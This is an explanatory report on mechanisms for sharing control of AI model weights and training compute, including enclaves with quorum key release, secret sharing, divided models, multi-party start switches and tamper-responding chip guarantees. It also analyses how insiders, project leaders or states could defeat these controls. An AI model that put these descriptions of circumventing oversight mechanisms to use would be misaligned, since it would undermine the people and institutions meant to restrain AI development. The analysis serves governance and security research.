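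One answer is to unlock the weights only inside a secure enclave, out of reach of the people running the machine. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe how the key gets there:

1. The project encrypts the weights and stores the file anywhere it likes. A separate key service keeps the key.
2. An enclave starts up and creates a temporary pair of keys. Anyone can use the public one to lock a message, but only this enclave can open it.
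3. The hardware signs an attestation that identifies the program in the enclave and includes the temporary public key.
4. The key service checks the signature and compares the program with its list of approved ones. If they match, it locks the weights' key with the temporary public key and sends it.
5. The enclave opens the message, decrypts the weights in protected memory and runs the model.

The key service is the weak point for a charter. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that an intruder who took over the model owner's cloud account could access the weights with "a simple policy edit". A chief executive could tell the account's administrators to make the same edit, because they are employees.

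A quorum can take the place of the key service. In *QuorumOS*, open-source software from the key-management company Turnkey, one group of people approves a file, the manifest, that lists the exact program and its settings. Another group holds shares of the key, split by Shamir's method. Each share holder checks the enclave's attestation against the manifest, encrypts their share so that only that enclave can open it, and sends it. The shares come together only inside the enclave, and each holder's signature stays on record, so outsiders can see later who took part. The holders have the hardware maker's signature as evidence that the enclave is running the approved program, whereas the executives who used Shamir's cheque-signing machine had to trust that nobody had tampered with it.

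In QuorumOS, an enclave that already has the key can check a new enclave running the same application and pass the key on without asking the holders again. Cloud services need this because they constantly add machines. It would worry anyone writing a charter, though, because a quorum that thought it was approving ten machines may have approved ten thousand, unless the approved program itself sets a limit.

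Holders also need to know what the program does. An attestation contains only a fingerprint of the program, so it would not reveal a function that the project's engineers had added to send the weights out. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend software that anyone can rebuild from its source code into an identical copy. Each holder's own expert can then rebuild the program and check that its fingerprint matches the one in the attestation.

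Pattern Labs and Anthropic also read RAND's two highest security levels as requiring that the key never leave the enclave. Holders would then approve by signing a message instead of sending a share, so a corrupt quorum could not rebuild the key on a machine of its own. This raises the risk of lock-out, because if the only copies of the key are in the memory of running enclaves, a power failure that stopped all of them would destroy the model.

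Enclaves no longer slow AI chips much. Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, found that Nvidia's H100 chips processed 4–8% less text with the protection on, and that the loss shrank as the workload grew. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports a fairly stable gap, although a larger model reached its limit with fewer simultaneous requests when the protection was on. On Nvidia's newer B200 chips, Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found a loss of 1–3% with well-configured software and 30–40% with standard settings. Training slowed by 10–13%, entirely because the traffic between chips was encrypted.

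Asad and Grunseid, who work for a confidential-computing company, tested a single server with eight chips. They did not measure traffic between servers, which matters for training a frontier model on many thousands of chips. They also assumed the enclave was secure.

The parts of a quorum-controlled enclave exist, but mostly separately. Turnkey's *QuorumOS is now open source* reports more than two years of use in the company's own products. The software runs on Amazon's enclaves, and Turnkey lists versions for Google's and Microsoft's clouds as research. The software's documentation does not mention AI chips. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* gives a 70% chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch enclave-based services by mid-2027. Those services would mainly protect users' privacy, and a developer could run one while keeping sole control of the key.

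The guarantee also has limits that matter more for enforcing a charter than for protecting an ordinary customer. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists dangers that the company's protection does not cover, including a compromised key-release administrator, flaws in the approved program and physical attack. People with physical access to the machines have breached present-day enclaves, and Intel (2025) also excludes such attacks from its protection.

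The people with physical access to rented servers work for the cloud company. If an AGI project owns its machines, however, its leader employs the technicians and can give them months alone with the hardware. The lock then holds only if outsiders have custody of the machines that run the unlocked model, or at least post their own guards and cameras there. Even that may not be enough if the leader is a government. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) doubted that existing AI chips were secure enough against well-resourced states.

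### Computing on weights that stay locked

Fully homomorphic encryption can avoid unlocking the weights at all. It lets a computer add and multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them, and the decrypted result matches that of the ordinary calculation. A project could encrypt every weight, run the model on any machine, and get an encrypted answer that only the key holders could open. If the holders split the key so that decryption required a quorum, the quorum would control every answer, which is much stronger control than approving an enclave once.

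The method is also far too slow. In *OML*, a talk on distributing models without giving up control of them, Cheng (2025) put the overhead at around 1,000 times, so a one-second calculation would take about 17 minutes. The method also works only on whole numbers, so the project would have to round the weights, which may make the model worse. Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged in June 2025 that the method was not mature enough for running AI at scale.

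The holders would also need proof that each item they were asked to decrypt was an answer. An encrypted answer looks just like an encrypted block of weights, so a dishonest operator could otherwise get the holders to decrypt the weights piece by piece.

Secret sharing is a faster method. Suppose one weight is 5, and two servers hold shares of it, 12 and 10, which add up to 22, or 5 with the modulus of 17 from the earlier example. To multiply the weight by an input of 3, each server multiplies its own share by 3. One gets 36, which reduces to 2, and the other gets 30, which reduces to 13. These add up to 15, which is 5 × 3, and neither server has learned the weight.

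The next layer is harder to compute because its inputs, the results of the first layer, also exist only as shares. To multiply two shared numbers, the servers must combine each server's share of the first number with the other server's share of the second, and doing that safely requires exchanging disguised messages. Many models also replace every negative number with zero at certain points, and neither server's share is enough to determine whether a number is negative. A large model needs a vast number of these steps for every word.

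Researchers are actively working on the problem, and *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (2026) cites several new systems from 2026 alone. But the tests are still small. Those in *FuseFSS* (2026) used two servers with one chip each, processing 128 tokens (words or pieces of words) for one request at a time. According to its title, an earlier system cited in *FESC* (2026) allows secure use of a model with 7 billion weights "in five minutes". The largest models have hundreds of billions to a few trillion weights.

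The security proof for FuseFSS also assumes that both servers follow the agreed procedure, even if they try to learn what they can from it. A leader who ran one server might not follow it. Some newer systems aim to withstand such cheating, but none can help if the same person controls both servers, because the two shares are enough to recover a weight.

### Dividing the model itself

A model can also run on many machines that each hold only some of its layers, so nobody needs to hold the whole model. Each machine runs its layers and passes the result to the next. The chips work at nearly full speed because they compute on unencrypted numbers.

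A participant could still collect every part of the weights over time by repeatedly leaving and rejoining under a new name. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence designed for strangers who pool their computers to train a model and share the income from it. This arrangement works only if no participant can take the complete model.

About every 30 seconds, neighbouring machines change their weights in ways that cancel out. For example, if one layer multiplies by 6 and the next by 5, together they multiply by 30. The machines choose a random number, say 2, then multiply the first layer by it and divide the second by it. The layers become 12 and 2.5, and their product is still 30. At the next change the machines choose 5, and the layers become 60 and 0.5. A thief who copied the first layer before the second change and the next layer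 after it has 12 and 0.5, which multiply to 6 instead of 30. In a real model the random number is a square table of numbers, with more than four million entries for a model with a billion weights, so the thief cannot guess it. The machines discard each table after use.

In tests on two small models, 10,000 such changes left performance essentially the same. Running the model took 3% longer and used 10% more chip memory. Long and colleagues also tested an attack in which a thief stitches together layers from different times and retrains the result until it works. This took about 60% of the compute needed to train the model from scratch.

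These figures are promising but preliminary. The experiments simulated the whole network on one machine, using models with about a billion weights or fewer. Real participants would be far apart, and every word of an answer would have to cross the network between them. Long and colleagues mention earlier systems that reached about six tokens a second with a model of 70 billion weights spread across many computers.

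The scheme also assumes that most participants are honest and that no attacker supplies more than a small share of the machines. A leader who owned the data centres would break both assumptions. Because nobody ever holds the full weights, nobody can inspect them, including a board that wanted to examine its own project's model. Long and colleagues acknowledge that this prevents safety testing and could help people run harmful models that no authority could take down.

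| Method | Who can read the full weights | Cost of running the model | Maturity in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave with quorum approval | The approved program | 1–8% slower if well configured | Parts in commercial use |
| Fully homomorphic encryption | Nobody without the key | About 1,000 times more computing | Too slow for large models |
| Secret-shared weights | Nobody, unless the servers collude | Heavy traffic between servers | Small laboratory tests |
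| Divided model with changing weights | Nobody, if most participants are honest | 3% slower in simulation | Simulation with small models |

The enclave is the only method that will be practical soon for a frontier model, but it is also the only one that assembles the complete weights in one place.

### MacAskill's nine founders

The philosopher William MacAskill combined several of these ideas in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, which Forethought published on 26 January 2026. He modelled his proposal on Intelsat, the organisation that countries set up in the 1960s to run communication satellites together. He called the note a work in progress and said he was sure many of its specifics were wrong.

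The project would have nine founding members: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to making advanced chips. Taiwan would not be a founder, to make it easier for China to join later. The United States would have 52% of the votes and the other eight founders 15% between them. Other countries in good standing would get 10%, and the remaining 23% would be for sale, although companies that bought a stake could not vote.

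A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could decide them alone. Deploying a model, releasing its weights and setting the values it is trained to follow would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. The project would hire one or more companies to build the AI, and half of its data centres would be in the United States.

Two technical safeguards would back up these rules. If feasible, each founder would receive part of the encrypted weights, and two thirds of the founders would have to act together to decrypt the model. The leaders of all the founding countries would also have access to kill switches in the data centres. MacAskill wants both safeguards because the United States might take full control of the data centres once AGI exists.

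In the footnotes to the newsletter version, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, MacAskill suggests using Shamir's secret sharing to divide the weights. In practice, the founders would each hold a share of the key. With nine founders and a two-thirds threshold, any six could open the weights and any four could block access by refusing.

| Group of founders | Can open | Can block |
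|---|---|---|
| United States alone | No | No |
| The four chip-making countries | No | Yes |
| The five intelligence partners | No | Yes |
| United States and any five others | Yes | Yes |
| The eight others without the United States | Yes | Yes |

The five intelligence partners would need at least one chip-making country to open the weights. Of the 84 possible groups of exactly six founders, 28 do not include the United States. With 52% of the votes, the United States could veto any major decision, but with one share in nine it could not stop six other founders from decrypting the model.

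If each of the eight other founders independently had a 10% chance of going along with an American seizure, the United States would have a 0.04% chance of getting the five it needed. At 50% each, its chance would be 36%. All eight rely on American trade or military protection, so American pressure could sway several of them at once.

Dividing the model itself would not protect it as well as dividing a key, because five shares of a key reveal nothing about it. To ensure that any six founders had the whole model but no five did, they would have to cut it into 126 parts and withhold each part from a different group of five, just as Shamir's scientists needed a lock for each group. Each founder would hold 56 parts. But five founders together would be missing only one part, and could probably train a replacement for a small fraction of the model's original cost.

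The shared key may not help if someone seizes the data centres, because the model would probably already be running with its weights unlocked. A kill switch could still stop the machines. MacAskill does not say whether one founder could use a switch alone, or whether it would shut the machines down or wreck them. If one founder is enough, and each has a 1% chance a year of using the switch by mistake or for leverage, the chance of at least one such use is 8.6% a year and about 60% over ten years.

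MacAskill concedes in another footnote that the United States might not accept the switches. He describes a milder version suggested by his colleague Lukas Finnveden, in which each founder owns a fixed fraction of the chips and can destroy only its own. This would be easier to agree on but would restrain the United States much less. If chip ownership matched voting shares, the other eight founders could together destroy only 15% of the chips.

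MacAskill also drafted a treaty, which contains neither the shared key nor the kill switches. It drops the requirement that two thirds of the founders agree to major decisions and keeps only the requirement for two thirds of the votes. The United States would then need another 14.7% of the votes, which it could seek from countries that had bought a stake, without persuading any other founder.

### After the weights are unlocked

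A quorum controls who may open the weights, but not what people ask the model to do afterwards. Suppose six founders approve an enclave so that the project can serve hospitals. That evening, the same running model could plan a coup for the project's director without further approval from the founders.

Enclaves can make this harder to discover, because many designs hide users' questions and answers from the machine's operator, and the same protection would hide a director's requests from the key holders. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that protecting the weights and protecting users' data are independent choices. A charter lock could therefore keep the weights secret while giving outside auditors a record of how senior staff use the model.

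The approved program could also enforce some limits itself, for example by erasing the key after a week unless the quorum renews its approval. For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline except when a new enclave needs the key. Scher and Thiergart recommend keeping the weights inside one data centre and monitoring it closely, because otherwise a verifier has to find every running copy. All of these measures work only if the quorum plans them before it opens the weights. If the weights reach a machine outside the enclaves, the quorum cannot get them back by a later vote.

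Someone can also copy much of a model's capability without using its weights, by training another model on its answers. Cheng argues that no protection can be perfect against a person who can ask unlimited authorised questions, so owners should cap the number. A project serving millions of people would struggle to set a cap that stopped a determined insider but kept the service useful.

### The next model

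Locking one model's weights does not restrict access to its successor's, and the project's leaders could train that successor without the key holders' consent.

The know-how is much harder to lock up than the weights. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, note that weights are files that a company can keep on a few secure servers, while the methods for producing them are scattered through code, documents, conversations and people's memories. They recommend dividing the knowledge so that few people have all of it. That may slow a thief, but the head of the project can ask each group for its piece.

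A leader who cannot get past the quorum may also be able to wait until training an equivalent model is much cheaper. "Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" estimates that, from 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the compute needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. If that continued, matching a model that cost $1 billion to train would cost about $125 million two years later and $16 million after four, even if chips did not improve.

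MacAskill has a separate rule for successor models that members train on their own. Members would need the project's approval, and would have to accept oversight, to train any model with more than 10^27 arithmetic operations. On the same trend, after two years a run just under that limit would produce a model that had once taken 8 × 10^27 operations, so the draft treaty lets the project change the limit over time. When the project itself trained a new model, the founders would have to encrypt it and divide the key before anyone could take a copy, but the director would decide when to tell the founders that the model existed.

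### Copies that nobody can rule out

Attestation can show that a particular enclave is running a particular program now, but no test can show that nobody copied the weights earlier, because copying a file leaves the original unchanged. A trillion weights stored at one byte each would fit on a pocket-sized drive.

The risk of an unlocked copy is greatest before the lock exists. A training run saves the weights repeatedly in case of a crash, and engineers copy them to other machines for testing. Under MacAskill's plan, a private contractor's employees would do this work. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that one badly protected backup can defeat the arrangement. If there are ten places where an unlocked copy might survive, and each has an independent 2% chance of being overlooked, the chance that at least one copy remains is about 18%.

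Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two ways to reduce this risk. The project can train on well-guarded ordinary machines, encrypt the weights and immediately destroy the unencrypted version, but outsiders must then trust that it destroyed every unencrypted copy. Or it can train inside enclaves from the beginning, so that even the owner never sees the weights. This gives outsiders much better evidence that no unencrypted copy exists, but adds at least the 10–13% overhead that Asad and Grunseid measured. The evidence also depends on the enclaves having stayed secure throughout training, while a project that owns its machines had physical access to them.

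Destroying a key is a poor commitment device because other parties cannot verify that the model is gone. Suppose the nine founders decide to give up a dangerous model permanently. If four of them destroy their shares, the remaining five cannot decrypt the file. But even if the four did this on a live broadcast, with observers from rival countries in the room, the observers could not know whether they had kept copies of their shares or whether an unencrypted copy of the weights existed elsewhere.

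A dishonest project can destroy its key but keep a hidden copy of the model, and it gains if its rivals relax because they believe the model is gone. Rivals who understand this will give little weight to the key's destruction, so an honest project that destroys its key loses the model and gains little of the trust it wanted in return.

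## Shared control over compute

Locking one model's weights does not stop a project's leaders from training another model. Training a frontier model takes an enormous amount of compute, so some researchers have proposed locking the chips as well. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, explain why chips are easier to control than code or data, which anyone can copy. A frontier training run needs thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that draws a great deal of power, so outsiders can detect it. Sellers can withhold chips from a buyer, inspectors can count them, and very few companies can make them.

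One proposal from Sastry and colleagues is to share control over the "start switch" for large training runs, so that the chips begin a job only if several parties have signed it. They call the idea speculative and suggest that only extreme circumstances might justify it. The 19 coauthors disagree about which of the paper's proposals would be desirable.

### One training run, from request to expiry

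Sastry and colleagues describe the mechanism only in outline. Regulators, independent auditors or an international body would hold digital "votes" and "vetoes", and modified chips would process a job only once it carried the required signatures. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Part II* of a report commissioned by the British research agency ARIA, add a procedure that could let chips get approval before they exchange any data. The steps below combine the two accounts and use invented figures.

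Suppose a project wants to train a model with 10^27 arithmetic operations on 100,000 chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second. The run will take about 116 days. Five outside parties hold signing keys, and each licence lasts 30 days.

1. The project sends the five parties a description of the run, including a digital fingerprint of the training program, the number of chips and a cap on total operations.
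2. Each party's experts examine the request, and the parties that approve it sign. The signed request is the licence.
3. A small guarantee processor beside each chip checks the signatures against public keys that the factory installed. It then receives the keys it needs to exchange encrypted data with the other chips named in the licence.
4. The run starts. The guarantee processors count the operations and block any that would exceed the cap.
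5. After 30 days the licence expires and the chips stop, unless the parties have signed a new one. The project needs four licences to finish the run.

A signatory who later changes their mind cannot rely on ordering the chips to stop, because the project controls the cables leading to its chips and can block the message. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, the first part of the ARIA report, conclude that the only reliable off-switch is a licence that lapses unless someone renews it. A signatory therefore has a veto only if the chips always require their signature. In a vote, each signature counts as one vote, and the chips require a certain number of them, as with threshold signatures.

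Short licences give the signatories more chances to stop a bad run, but like a dead-man's switch, they can cause an accidental shutdown. If the chips require all five signatures, and each party independently has a 1% chance of missing a deadline, there is an 18% chance that at least one of the four licences will be late. If any four signatures are enough, the chance falls to 0.4%.

Signatories also need to know enough about a run to judge it, but the details may be trade secrets. Sastry and colleagues suggest research into zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a claim is true without revealing the information behind it. They also warn that a start switch could concentrate power as well as spread it. It would stop one reckless developer from acting alone, but each veto holder could block useful advances. They point to other fields where giving many people vetoes has blocked the goals the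 vetoes were meant to serve. They cite permissive action links, the locks on US nuclear weapons, as a precedent, though those locks do not restrain the president.

### A processor that guards the chip

Petrie and colleagues propose the most detailed hardware design for this kind of control, which they call flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. Each AI chip would share a sealed enclosure with a guarantee processor that handles everything going in or out of the chip. The guarantee processor would be able to read the chip's instructions, encrypt its data and sign statements about its work. Its design would be public so that countries that distrust each other could inspect it.

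The signed statements record how many operations each group of chips contributes to a model, so they can be combined. If three groups contribute 2, 3 and 4 × 10^24 operations, their guarantee processors can add these up and issue a single statement that the model took less than 10^25 operations, without revealing the exact total or anything about the training method.

Receipts can also help show what a project has not done. In 30 days, the 100,000 chips in the example can perform about 2.6 × 10^26 operations. If the project has receipts for all that capacity, including idle time, and none of them belongs to a forbidden run, those chips did not carry out a forbidden run that month. Receipts provide no evidence about chips the project has hidden.

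The enclosure can be tamper-evident or tamper-responding. A tamper-evident enclosure shows that someone has broken into it. Petrie and Aarne consider this sufficient for proving what a project has done, because an owner who wants to hide cheating will fear discovery. A promise about the future needs more protection, because the owner may later stop caring about being discovered. A tamper-responding enclosure has sensors that detect an intrusion and cause the device to erase its secret keys. The device can also ruin the chip, perhaps with a surge of voltage, by permanently changing tiny circuits throughout the chip, or with a material that burns intensely on its surface. The trigger is separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can set it off remotely, as they could with a kill switch.

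Engineers have used protective enclosures for small security devices for decades, but an AI chip can give off up to 1,200 watts of heat, so its enclosure has to let cooling air or liquid through without giving an attacker a way in. Petrie and Aarne think state attackers can probably defeat even the best current enclosures, though they could not estimate the cost per device.

That cost matters more for some attacks than for others. Aarne and Petrie (2025) point out in *Part III* of the report that a thief may need to break only one device to extract a model's weights, whereas getting around a limit on training requires breaking many. Mass tampering is also easier to detect. If a leader tampers with 10,000 of a project's 100,000 chips, an inspector who examines 50 at random has a 99.5% chance of finding at least one, provided that the tampering leaves traces.

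### Four uses for the same hardware

Petrie and colleagues distinguish several ways to use the device, which differ in who decides what the chips may do.

| Use | Who sets the limit | What the chips do |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Nobody limits the chips | Produce evidence that the owner can choose to share |
| Binding commitment | The owner, for a fixed period | Block anything outside the commitment until the period ends |
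| Ruleset | A group of approvers, with the same rules for everyone | Block whatever the rules forbid |
| Discretionary licence | An authority, case by case | Work only while the licence is valid |

The start switch is a discretionary licence, and several parties share authority over it. They can consider facts that no chip can observe, such as a failed safety audit, but they can also treat one owner worse than another. A ruleset is harder to abuse in this way because it applies to everyone, but the people who write it have to define every forbidden computation in advance.

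A binding commitment is the closest of the four to Schelling's idea, because the owner voluntarily gives up an option and others can check that it is gone. Petrie and colleagues suggest that owners renew their commitments well before they expire. For example, if a project commits its chips for a year and renews the commitment every six months, outsiders will have at least six months' warning if it decides to stop.

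All four share some limitations. A chip cannot detect the purpose of a computation, such as whether someone is looking for software flaws to repair them or to exploit them. A developer can also divide a large system into several smaller models, train each one below the limit, and send each question to whichever model handles it best. Petrie and colleagues expect such a system to be less capable than a single large model, and suggest setting limits low enough to account for this.

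### How the rules would change

Rules for AI chips will need frequent changes, since the technology moves quickly and early versions will contain mistakes. Aarne and Petrie describe a scheme in which a few major states or groups of states act as approvers, and the factory stores their public keys in every device.

Suppose three approvers sign a ruleset on 1 January that lasts three months. If they agree on a new one before 1 April, all three sign it and owners install it. If they disagree, any two can extend the current rules. If no two will sign an extension, the chips either stop working or switch to a baseline ruleset, a simple set of permissions built into the device.

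Expiry dates force owners to adopt new rules, because otherwise an owner who disliked them could keep the old ones. Requiring unanimity prevents one group of states from using the rules against another, but it also lets the approver most willing to take risks decide how strict new rules can be. A majority could act faster, but it might abuse its power, for example by slowing down a type of chip that only one country uses. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect powerful states to insist on a veto.

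The number of signatures needed for an extension involves a similar trade-off. If one is enough, an approver could publicly sign a stricter ruleset while secretly extending the old one for its own hidden chips. If two of the three are needed, two approvers could threaten to let everyone's chips lapse unless the third gave in.

Chips could attest to which rules they are running, but an owner might claim that any missing chips were lost in transit. A technical remedy would be to keep each approver's signing key inside a guarantee processor that numbers everything it signs and cannot sign two conflicting versions. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to further research.

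A baseline ruleset would make a lapse less damaging. It could always allow work on small groups of chips with slow connections to the outside, as well as specific jobs that the authorities had permanently approved, such as running a model they considered safe. Aarne and Petrie compare it to a bill of rights, because no later rule could take these permissions away. This also means that nobody could reliably correct a mistake in it, such as the approval of a model that later turned out to be dangerous. Aarne and Petrie expect a baseline ruleset to be too hard to build for the first generation of devices.

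### Limits on future rules

The researcher David Dalrymple, known as davidad, originally wanted the chips themselves to restrict future rules so that, for example, no update could make the devices report their owners' activities to a government. Owners could then accept the devices without trusting every later set of approvers. Petrie and colleagues, who include Dalrymple, concluded that such restrictions are "most likely not feasible", at least in early versions.

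To restrict future rules, engineers would need a formal language for writing every ruleset, with exact definitions of ideas such as "backdoor" or "reporting home". The language would have to be general enough to cover technology that does not yet exist, but simple enough for people to work out what any rule would do. A layer of firmware, the basic software inside the device, would then check each new ruleset against the definitions. Nobody could update that layer, so it would have to be correct from the start. Even if engineers managed all this, Petrie and colleagues saw little guarantee that the people with power over the rules would choose to restrict themselves.

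A simpler option is for the charter to permanently require an outside board to sign every update. The device would only have to check one signature against one stored key, which existing technology can do. But this protects the board's right to sign and doesn't keep the rules strict. If the board signed an update that raised the licensing threshold from 10^27 operations to 10^30, its key would still be in the device, but it might be years before any run was large enough to need a licence.

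Aarne and Petrie offer a more practical limit called a ratchet, under which the rules can only become more permissive. The approvers could create one by leaving updates optional, since owners would install only those that gave them more freedom. This would protect owners from abusive new rules, but the approvers could not tighten the rules to close a loophole or respond to a newly discovered danger.

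A ratchet would therefore have to start strict. Aarne and Petrie imagine a major accident that convinces governments that advanced AI is dangerous but leaves them unsure how dangerous. New chips might then block all computations above a moderate size, and the approvers could add exceptions as they learned more. Better training methods would gradually weaken even this arrangement.

### Whether states would keep an agreement

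Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to ask whether two rival states would abide by limits on AI development. Each state receives 1 if both comply. If either breaks the agreement, a race follows. W is the value of winning that race, d is the chance that it ends in a catastrophe for both sides, and p is the chance that the state that cheated first wins if there is no catastrophe. Losing and catastrophe both count as 0. A state will comply if it would get less than 1 on average by cheating:

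W × (1 − d) × p < 1

Aarne and Petrie suggest that W might be 1.5 and d at least 10%. They based d on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, in which the median respondent gave at least a 5% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. They doubled the 5% because the survey question allowed for countries cooperating, and because a race could also cause lesser disasters, such as a great-power war. With these values, a state will comply unless its chance of winning after cheating is above 74%.

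The table applies the formula to other values. Each entry is the highest chance of winning at which a state would still comply.

| Value of winning (W) | 5% risk of catastrophe | 10% risk | 33% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 70% | 74% | 99.5% |
| 2 | 53% | 56% | 75% |
| 5 | 21% | 22% | 30% |
| 10 | 11% | 11% | 15% |

If the other side detects the cheating immediately, the cheater's chance of winning stays near 50%. Quick detection can therefore protect an agreement in the first two rows but not in the last two. In the model, even a certain win would not justify cheating if the danger d is above 1 − 1/W, which is 33% when W is 1.5. Aarne and Petrie print this threshold as 1/W, but that does not follow from their inequality.

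A state that is ahead needs more persuading to join. If it has an 80% chance of winning without an agreement and W is 1.5, it will join only if it thinks the risk of catastrophe is above 17%. A weaker rival could offer concessions to make the agreement more attractive.

Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that losing a race to another country is probably not as bad as a catastrophe. If losing is worth 0.3 instead of 0, the 74% limit falls to 68%. They also assume that any detected violation ends the agreement, whereas real governments might argue for months about a refused inspection.

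### When one side escapes in secret

The results depend heavily on p, and Aarne and Petrie think p would often be lower if states only verified each other's conduct than if their chips enforced binding rules. When states rely on verification, their chips can still do anything, so a state that catches the other cheating can abandon the limits the same day, and the cheater gains little.

Binding rules prevent a state from walking away, but it might spend years secretly looking for a flaw in the devices. If it found one that let it unlock all its chips at once, its rival's chips would keep enforcing the rules until the rival found its own way out. Suppose this raises the cheater's chance of winning from 50% to 85%. With W at 1.5 and a 10% risk of catastrophe, the cheater's expected value rises from 0.68 to 1.15, so cheating is now better for it than complying.

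An approver that had escaped could also refuse to sign any new ruleset, which would prevent its rivals from legally loosening their restrictions. If the current rules could not be extended, it could even let its rivals' chips shut down. Aarne and Petrie think the mere possibility of such a disadvantage might stop important states from accepting binding rules.

With verification, however, all the unrestricted chips would be available for a sudden, dangerous race if the agreement collapsed. Binding rules might also be safer if a state could gain a decisive strategic advantage within hours of cheating, before anyone could respond. Aarne and Petrie did not find that plausible in April 2025, and concluded that verification would probably be more stable than binding rules as long as it covered the dangers that led states to make the agreement. AI that could carry out a large cyberattack in an afternoon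 would weaken that conclusion.

### What engineers can build

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari 2026) rated 20 mechanisms in April 2026 on a four-point scale: currently deployable, near-term, requires R&D, and speculative. Most of the mechanisms a charter lock would use are near the speculative end.

| Mechanism | Rating |
|---|---|
| Several parties must sign before a training run starts | Speculative |
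| Off-switches built into chips | Requires R&D |
| Counting operations on the chip | Requires R&D |
| Evidence from guarantee processors | Requires R&D |
| Licences for training runs that the hardware enforces | Requires R&D |
| Remote attestation with existing commercial technology | Near-term |
| Legal duties to report large training runs | Currently deployable |
| Physical inspection of data centres | Currently deployable |
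| Cloud companies refusing access to customers | Currently deployable |

Ansari found no prototype of multi-party control. Nobody had settled how to manage the keys, who should choose the signatories, how much delay the approvals would add, or what should happen when a signatory does not respond.

Other parts are closer to existing products. Intel already sells processors with features that customers pay to unlock. One proposed off-switch would spread thousands of tiny security blocks across a chip, each of which would stop working without a fresh licence. With 10,000 blocks of 40,000 transistors each, it would use about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors on Nvidia's H100 chip. Ansari doubts that blocks this small could also resist an attacker who measures their power use or disturbs their voltage. RAND describes another scheme, in which chips would drop to 1% of their normal speed when a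 licence expired.

The H100 can also check that its firmware is genuine, attest to what it is running and count its own operations. As with the enclaves described earlier, these features do not stop a physical attack by the chip's owner. The counters are accessible through the firmware, so Ansari considers them the weakest option against someone determined to cheat.

The law has not gone much further. Ansari reviewed the rules in the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom. The EU puts extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations. A 2023 US executive order required reports on large training runs, but the next administration revoked it in January 2025. The UK relies on voluntary testing. None of the three had an independent technical way to check the compute figures that developers reported. American export controls restrict who can buy advanced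 chips, but do not themselves provide a way to check what happens to the chips after the sale.

New hardware would also take years to have an effect. Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to add guarantee processors to their designs, and that older chips would remain useful at the frontier for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. If manufacturers started at the beginning of 2027, the change would be complete between late 2030 and late 2034. A quicker option is to replace the network card that links a server to the rest of the data centre with one that acts as the guarantee processor. This could work on existing machines and might not require the chip maker's help, but an attacker could disconnect the card more easily.

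### One project's leaders instead of a rival state

The ARIA report is mainly about states that distrust each other. A charter has to restrain the leaders of one organisation, which changes several of the report's conclusions.

Verification alone is less useful within an AGI project than between states. A state that catches its rival cheating can respond by racing too, but the board of an AGI project has no chips of its own. If the board learns that the chief executive has started a forbidden run, it can only complain, sue or ask a government to act. Evidence from the chips would help most if someone had already agreed to respond to it, such as an electricity supplier with a contract to cut the power.

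The prize is also larger. In the seizure game described earlier, a leader could eventually gain 50 by seizing control and 5 by sharing it, so W is 10. With a 10% risk of catastrophe, Aarne and Petrie's formula implies that the leader would cheat if the chance of success were above 11%, so detection that left the leader with an even chance would not deter cheating. But a company faces police, courts and a far more powerful government, so early detection might push its leader's chances well below 11%. This protection disappears once the project has a decisive strategic advantage.

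The danger of a one-sided escape depends on who else is locked. If only one project has installed the lock, its leader gains no special advantage over rivals by escaping, though outsiders could still suffer if they had trusted the lock and stopped watching the project. If every major project uses the same device, a leader who finds a flaw in it can race ahead while the others remain restricted. The project whose AI systems were best at finding such flaws would be the most likely to escape. It would therefore make sense to combine the lock with inspections and receipts, so that others would notice an escape.

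The update scheme needs changing too. If the project's leader is one of the approvers and every approver must sign new rules, the leader can veto any tightening. Making updates optional would not solve this, because the leader owns the chips and would install only the updates that loosened the rules. A charter's rules therefore need to expire, and the outside approvers should be able to tighten them without the leader's consent. For a simple limit, such as a maximum number of operations, a device can compare the old and new figures and require more signatures for an increase than for a reduction. It would be difficult for a device to determine whether a complicated new ruleset was stricter or looser than the old one.

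States that license each other's training runs mainly want to know how capable the model will be. The signatories of a charter would also need to know whether it will be loyal to the chief executive. A licence that named only the number of operations would not help with this, so the signatories' own experts would have to examine the training program and data for hidden instructions, as they would an enclave's program.

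Like a lock on the weights, a start switch for training does not restrict what leaders do with models they can already run. The proposal by Sastry and colleagues would also cover some jobs that run existing models. The signatories could cap the compute available for the project's internal use. But Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that their devices cannot verify who really benefits from a computation, so the signatories would need records from outside the chips to identify internal work.

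Leaders whose project owns its data centres can also attack the hardware directly, as they could with an enclave. Ansari expects companies that try to evade chip controls to attack mostly the firmware and the licence checks, while states can take apart and alter individual chips. An AGI project might begin with a company's abilities and gain a state's as its AI improved. Since altering chips one at a time is slow, the leaders would have to finish before the inspectors returned or find a flaw they could exploit on all the chips at once.

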